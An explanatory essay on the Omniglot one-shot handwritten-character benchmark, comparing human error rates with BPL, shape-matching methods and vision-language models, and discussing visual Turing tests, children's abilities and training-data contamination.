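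Other recent studies have used their own trials, so progress on the original trials is hard to track. Zou and Kurtz argued in 2024 that their method, which also has no background training, meets a higher standard than the one Omniglot's creators set. But its 29.0% error rate within alphabets comes from 1,000 new trials, so it is not strictly comparable with the 6.75%.

### Can a network learn characters from a printed font?

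In *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard (2020) trained networks on the printed characters that the Omniglot workers had copied. They report 92.2% accuracy in a 20-way test and list it beside the human figure of 95.5%, which comes from a very different test.

In each of 20 runs, Jin and Rinard picked 20 characters at random from the test set, trained a new network on one printed image of each, and tested it on all 20 handwritten copies of each. They then averaged the results. The candidates could come from different alphabets, which usually makes the task easier. Every test drawing was also a copy of one of the printed images. In the original test, both images being compared are handwritten copies, so either one may have mistakes that the other lacks.

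Their result is still interesting because the network saw no handwriting during training. Most of its accuracy came from the way they altered the printed images. With ordinary deformations, such as tilting, stretching and blurring, the network was 71.9% accurate. Accuracy rose to 90.8% when they then changed each image's pixels to make the network more likely to misclassify it, and trained the network on the result. It reached 92.2% when they also added earlier training images as faint backgrounds, so that the network had to learn which marks belonged to the character.

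This result is not evidence about the original conditions. Jin and Rinard could get such evidence by training a new network for each original run on its 20 handwritten support images, then testing it on that run's test images.

### What does the success of shape matching say about the test?

Several methods for the original task learn nothing from other characters. Those that tolerate greater differences in shape get much better results.

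| Method | Differences it tolerates | Errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison | Almost none | 313 |
| Modified Hausdorff distance | Ink slightly out of place | 155 |
| Stroke matching | Changes in size, position and the course of a stroke | 31 |
| Distortable canvas | Smooth bending and stretching | 27 |

The distortable canvas made nine more errors than people, which could easily be chance, and 14 more than BPL, which is less likely to be chance. So a program can get within a few percentage points of human accuracy on this test without training on other alphabets or modeling the marks as pen strokes, but it needs a good rule for how much two drawings of the same shape can differ. In BPL's lesion tests, too, the estimate of variation mattered far more than the learned preferences about strokes.

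The distortable canvas still relies on prior knowledge. Yu and colleagues supplied the rule themselves, as an attempt to copy abilities that people may be born with. The result is therefore consistent with Lake and colleagues' argument that people never learn such tasks from scratch, but it shows that the necessary knowledge can be much more general than BPL's. The idea that an image is like a rubber sheet could apply to a drawing of a giraffe as well as to a letter.

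Omniglot's drawings probably suit shape matching because people copied them from the same printed examples. In ordinary handwriting, only some people put a bar through a 7, and stretching a 7 without a bar cannot add one.

The same program's results on MNIST, where people wrote digits in their own way, fit this explanation. Given one example of each digit, it was about 80% accurate with ten candidates, compared with over 93% on Omniglot with 20. The MNIST score depends on a single set of ten examples, and an unusual 4 or 7 among them could have lowered it. Still, the error rate was about three times as high with half as many candidates, which suggests that the original Omniglot test contains little of the variation that makes everyday handwriting hard to match by shape.

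## Does a human-level error rate mean the model recognises characters as people do?

A human-level error rate does not mean the model recognises characters as people do, because it measures how often the model is wrong, not which drawings it gets wrong. If a person and a model each miss 18 of the 400 original trials, both have an error rate of 4.5%, but they may have missed entirely different trials. The person may have confused letters that differ only in a small loop, while the model went wrong wherever a line had a gap in it.

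The models that come closest to people on this test, all within a few percentage points of the human error rate, work in very different ways. BPL searches for shared pen strokes, the AttentiveMatcher compares patches, and the distortable canvas stretches images. They cannot all work as people do, so a similar error rate is weak evidence that any one of them does.

### How could researchers compare the errors themselves?

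The simplest way is to go trial by trial, but raw agreement is misleading when both sides are nearly always right. A person and a program that share none of their 18 errors still agree on 364 of the 400 trials. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of trials on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. If both have an error rate of 4.5%, e is 0.955² + 0.045², or 91.4%.

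| Shared errors (of 18 each) | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | −0.05 |
| 9 | 95.5% | 0.48 |
| 18 | 100% | 1 |

Two people would not agree perfectly either, so a model's κ with people needs to be compared with the κ between two groups of people. If many human errors are careless clicks, no model can predict them, and even a perfect model of human vision would get a low κ.

The wrong answers are also evidence of whether people and BPL recognise characters in the same way. Each trial has 19 wrong candidates, so two random wrong choices would match only about 5% of the time. If people and BPL usually chose the same wrong candidate, similar features of the drawings would probably be causing their errors.

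Response times would add information about the trials that people get right, which is nearly all of them. BPL scores every candidate, and a narrow gap between its top two scores marks a trial that it nearly got wrong. If BPL resembles people, people should respond more slowly on those trials.

Tests on altered drawings could reveal differences between people and models that the original images don't show. For example, BPL can shift or resize a whole character to fit a new drawing, but it has no parameter for rotating it. If the test image were tilted by 30 degrees, BPL would have to account for the tilt as a change in the strokes themselves, to which it assigns low probability, so people would probably recognise the character more accurately.

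None of these comparisons seems to exist for the 2015 experiment. Lake and colleagues list public archives for the dataset, BPL's source code and another set of tests, but not for the participants' classification answers. Their chart shows the average error rate and how much it varied between the ten alphabets, but not which drawings people got wrong.

People's answers would still be worth publishing, although there is only about one per trial. People probably gave about 13 answers on the 13 trials that BPL missed. If human errors were unrelated to BPL's, the expected number of wrong answers among these would be about 0.6, and the chance of three or more would be about 2%. Even this small sample could reveal a strong resemblance between human errors and BPL's. Researchers could find BPL's errors by rerunning its published code, though its search is partly random, so the list might change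 slightly.

### What are the other four Omniglot tasks?

BPL's developers did not rely on classification alone. They argued that people who learn a concept can do much more with it than recognise new examples, so they compared people and BPL on four other tasks as well:

- **Parsing:** work out which pen strokes make up a character, and in what order and direction.
- **New examples:** see one drawing of a character and draw the same character again.
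- **New characters for an alphabet:** see ten characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and invent another that could belong to it.
- **Free invention:** make up a new character without a particular alphabet to follow.

There is no single correct way to draw a new example, so these tasks have no error rate. Lake and colleagues instead used "visual Turing tests", named after Alan Turing's idea of having a judge try to tell a machine from a person. A judge sees one set of drawings by people and one by a program, and tries to pick the program's. The percentage of correct answers is called the identification level. The ideal result for a program is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

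| Task | Identification level for BPL | Judges | Judges reliably above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 59% | 30 | 6 |
| New examples | 52% | 48 | 3 |
| New characters for an alphabet | 49% | 35 | 8 |
| Free invention | 51% | 25 | 2 |

For the new examples, 18 people each drew 25 characters, which gave nine human drawings of each of 50 characters. BPL also made nine drawings of each. For each of 49 characters, judges saw the original with the two sets of nine beside it. The researchers redrew everyone's pen strokes with the same ink and matched the sizes of BPL's drawings to the human ones, so that judges could not rely on differences in ink or size.

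In the parsing test, judges watched two short films, one of a person drawing a character and one of BPL's strokes for the same character. They identified BPL's film 59% of the time, clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to 71% when the researchers randomised the order and direction of BPL's strokes, and to 67% when they played BPL's drawing backwards. BPL's stroke order is therefore more natural than a random one, but people can still see a difference between it and a person's.

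BPL does not predict how fast a pen moves. Viewers could not see this in the films, because every drawing took the same total time, divided among the strokes in proportion to their length. A test with real timing would have been harder for BPL to pass.

Thirty-six people invented one new character for each of ten alphabets, in that alphabet's style. They had three seconds once they began to draw, because a complicated character would obviously have been designed by a person. People in the free-invention task had the same limit.

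The 51% identification level for free invention comes from a version of BPL that reused strokes from 100 existing characters. The basic version, which generated its strokes from general statistics, had an identification level of 57%, and 11 of its 32 judges were reliably above chance.

### What does passing a visual Turing test show?

In the drawing test, most judges could not pick out BPL's drawings. This is an achievement, since the task was much easier with worse programs. When BPL allowed too much variation between drawings of a character, for example, judges identified its new examples 80% of the time. But a program could pass the test in several ways without drawing as people do.

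Judges can average near 50% even when some of them see a difference, because those who are consistently wrong cancel out those who are consistently right. In the test of new characters for an alphabet, the average was 49%, but Lake and colleagues report that eight of the 35 judges were reliably above chance and another ten were reliably below it. Judges who are consistently wrong can tell the two sets apart but have mistaken which is the machine's. So 18 judges, just over half, responded to some difference between the human and BPL characters, compared with the one or two expected by luck alone.

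Judges had little help in correcting such a mistake, because they saw their accuracy only after every ten trials and never learned which answers were right. Lake and colleagues have since put versions of the four tests online with feedback after every trial. People who learn from that feedback might do better than the original judges.

In a control experiment, Lake and colleagues showed judges the characters that BPL had invented for each alphabet, but paired them with the wrong alphabet. If judges were checking whether the characters matched the alphabet's style, they should have identified BPL more often. Instead, the identification level was 49% again. In their comments, judges who mentioned style disagreed about whether the computer or people would stray further from the examples. The 49% is therefore poor evidence that BPL captures an alphabet's style. It is better evidence that BPL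 can invent plausible characters, because judges identified the computer 68% of the time when a program merely redrew the example characters.

The supplement describes another experiment, on classifying alphabets, in which BPL captured style about as strongly as people did. So BPL may well be able to capture style, even though the visual Turing test could not show this. Lake and colleagues suggest that artists or professional copyists might notice differences that ordinary judges miss.

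BPL also needed adjustments for the drawing tasks. Weighting its drawing programs by probability, as in classification, would have made it use the most probable one almost every time it generated a new example. The researchers therefore used ten programs instead of five and gave the less probable ones more weight. For inventing characters, they corrected for BPL's tendency to draw strokes that overlapped unnaturally or filled too much of the page. These changes are reasonable, but they mean that the visual Turing test results and the 3.3% error rate come from slightly different versions of BPL.

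### Can drawings be compared without judges?

In *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022) replaced the judges with two measurements, recognisability and diversity. They trained neural networks to draw new versions of an Omniglot character from one image. They measured recognisability by how well a prototypical network could identify the drawings in a 20-way one-shot test. They measured diversity by using another network to extract features from the drawings of each character and calculating the standard deviation of those features.

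A program that copied the original image exactly would score well on recognisability but have no diversity, and one that scribbled would produce varied drawings that were hard to recognise. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, produced recognisable but repetitive drawings. Variational autoencoders, which are trained to give every training image a reasonable probability, produced more varied drawings that were harder to recognise. Boutin and colleagues found some designs that came close to the human values on both measures.

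This method can show how a model differs from people, while a visual Turing test shows only whether judges noticed a difference. But it compares averages, and two sets of drawings can vary by the same amount in different ways, for example one in slant and the other in proportions. The human values also come from Omniglot's original drawings, which are careful copies and probably vary less than freer drawings would.

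### Is there a single human level?

The 4.5% error rate belongs to adults, but other studies have tested children, who have much less experience of reading and drawing.

Kosoy, Lake and Tenenbaum (2017), in *One-shot Learning and Classification in Children*, tested whether children aged three to five who were better at working out how to draw or trace a character were also better at classifying new characters and objects. Their preliminary results suggested at least a weak relationship, independent of age. This fits the idea that people recognise characters partly by imagining how to draw them, but the relationship might also arise because children who pay more attention or see fine detail better do well at both tasks.

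*The Omniglot Jr. challenge* (Kosoy, Belyi and colleagues, 2021) collected Omniglot characters drawn by children aged three to six and trained BPL on them to find out whether a model that had matched adults would also describe people without years of practice. The published one-page abstract reports that BPL classified characters more accurately, which seems to mean more accurately than the children, and that its drawings looked more like an adult's. It gives no error rates or number of children, so the size of the difference is unknown.

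BPL's higher accuracy is a failure if the aim is to model how children learn. A program that resembled a four-year-old would make about as many mistakes, and on the same characters. Kosoy and colleagues therefore propose a new challenge of reproducing children's "distinctive pattern of mistakes", which a model could not do just by lowering its error rate.

Children's abilities to draw and to recognise drawings continue to develop after the age of six. Long, Fan and colleagues, in *Parallel developmental changes in children's drawing and recognition of visual concepts*, had children aged two to ten draw 48 kinds of object at a kiosk in a children's museum, and also studied their recognition of drawings. Stanford University's *Children's drawing and drawing recognition abilities change throughout childhood* (2024) reports that both abilities change throughout childhood. This work used familiar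 objects, such as dogs and clocks, rather than unfamiliar letters, so it does not give a human error rate for Omniglot at each age, but it makes a single figure for "human level" look doubtful. A claim that a model has reached human level should state at least the ages of the people it was compared with and the scripts they read.

### Do vision-language models recognise a character after it has been rotated?

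Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary text. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one drawing of each of Omniglot's 1,623 characters. In the rotation test, a model received two images and had to determine whether rotating the first could produce the second. The second image was the same drawing rotated by 10 to 90 degrees in half the pairs, and a different character, also rotated, in the other half. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

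The researchers also tested unchanged pairs and pairs in which one character was smaller. They repeated all three tests with handwritten English letters and with letters printed in Times New Roman.

| Test | Model | Omniglot | Handwritten English | Times New Roman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | GPT-5.2 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 100% |
| No change | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Rotation | GPT-5.2 | 75.6% | 67.8% | 74.3% |
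| Rotation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.9% | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| Size | GPT-5.2 | 79.7% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Size | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6% | 96.6% | 99.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 had similar overall accuracy on the rotated Omniglot pairs (76.9% and 75.6%) but made different kinds of error. Gemini correctly judged about 99% of the pairs showing different characters, but recognised only 55% of the rotated copies. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the copies and correctly judged about 81% of the different pairs.

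Nine people took a smaller version of the rotation test, with 60 pairs from five sets of letters, and made no mistakes. They averaged about 2.3 seconds for Times New Roman and 2.9 seconds for Malayalam. They saw only three of Omniglot's 50 scripts, so their 100% is not strictly comparable with the models' scores, but the gap is too large for the difference in scripts to explain much of it.

The researchers conclude that the models rely on familiarity with a script instead of its geometry. The size test supports this, since both models were nearly perfect on English letters and much worse on Omniglot. Within Omniglot, rare scripts were also harder than common ones. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognised 71% of resized Greek letters but only 4% of Braille ones. However, Braille characters consist of dots, so the difference may have as much to do with their shape as with how often the model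 had seen them.

Familiarity explains the rotation results less well. GPT-5.2 did no better on Times New Roman than on Omniglot, and both models did worse on handwritten English than on Omniglot. The difference between scripts also depended on the model. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5.2 recognised 34% of rotated Malayalam letters and 8% of rotated Braille letters, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 38% and 50%.

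GPT-5.2 may also have misunderstood the question. After the researchers showed it two worked examples, it recognised 85% of the rotated Malayalam letters instead of 34%, with hardly any more false matches. A score from one prompt can therefore greatly underestimate what a model can recognise, although the same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores are not a limit on current systems.

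The rotation test differs from the original one-shot test because its two matching images come from one person's drawing, while the original uses two people's drawings of the same character. A simple program that turned one image through every angle and compared the pixels would do very well on the rotation test, but pixel comparison had a 78.3% error rate on the original Omniglot trials. A model's rotation score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on those trials. Rotation is still a good example of a change that people handle easily, and a classification score would not reveal whether a model can handle it too.

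### Can a model trained on web data take a one-shot test at all?

Researchers could easily show a vision-language model a test image and 20 support images, but they could not be sure that it was learning from one example, because it may have seen the test images in training, possibly with their labels. Developers train these models on huge collections of images and text, much of it from the web, and seldom say exactly what the collections contain. Lake and colleagues released Omniglot's images over a decade ago, and other researchers have long had access to the original 400 trials.

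Removing those files from the training data would not make the characters new to the model. Tens of millions of people read Malayalam or Kannada, and both scripts are in the evaluation set. A model trained on thousands of pages of Malayalam has already learned its letters, as a Malayalam reader has. The invented scripts may also appear in the training data, because fans of films and novels write about them online.

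The same doubt applies to the CLIP and DINO scores that Lafargue and colleagues reported on the evaluation alphabets, since both models had learned from large image collections. A network that starts with random weights and trains only on the background set does not raise this doubt.

A web-trained model may have seen Omniglot during training, which makes a high score harder to interpret than a low one. Only five errors in the 400 trials could mean that the model is very good at learning new characters or that it had already been trained on these. Prior exposure would be unlikely to explain 100 errors, which is why the 2026 rotation results are still informative even if the models had seen Omniglot before.

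Testing a model on new characters would remove much of the doubt about whether its score depends on having seen Omniglot before. Researchers could ask people to invent several alphabets, have others copy them by hand, and keep the drawings offline until the test. If the model did much better on Omniglot than on equally difficult new alphabets, earlier exposure to Omniglot would be a likely reason. If it did equally well on both, its Omniglot score would reflect a general ability to match characters.

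### How much can classification alone reveal about concepts?

In their 2019 report, Lake and colleagues argued that a human-level error rate reveals too little about whether a model recognises characters as people do. They welcomed the progress on one-shot classification but found less progress on the other four tasks, and concluded that recent models were "still far from human-like concept learning". They see Omniglot as a challenge to build one model that can perform many tasks, because a person who learns a new character can recognise it, draw it, break it into parts and create new characters inspired by it.

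The best evidence for this view comes from the altered versions of BPL. The table shows their error rates and their identification levels from the visual Turing tests. Lake and colleagues did not run every version on every task.

| Version of BPL | Classification errors | New examples | New characters for an alphabet | Free invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.3% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
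| No learned preferences about types | 3.5% | 54% | 69% | 64% |
| Too much variation | 11.0% | 80% | – | – |
| No composition | 14.0% | 65% | – | 68% |

The first two versions classify characters almost equally well, and judges found their new examples about equally hard to identify as machine-made. But when the programs had to invent characters, judges identified the second version's far more often, so that version had lost something the classification test could not detect.

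There are also good reasons to keep the narrow test. Each classification trial has a correct answer known in advance, and the result does not depend on how attentive a judge is or how well the judge understands the way computers draw. The test also revealed two of the three faults in the table. Classification is useful in itself, too. Someone sorting the letters in an unfamiliar manuscript may need a program that matches them accurately, but not one that can invent new ones. For that purpose, a low error rate on similar drawings is the right evidence, whether or not the program recognises letters as people do.
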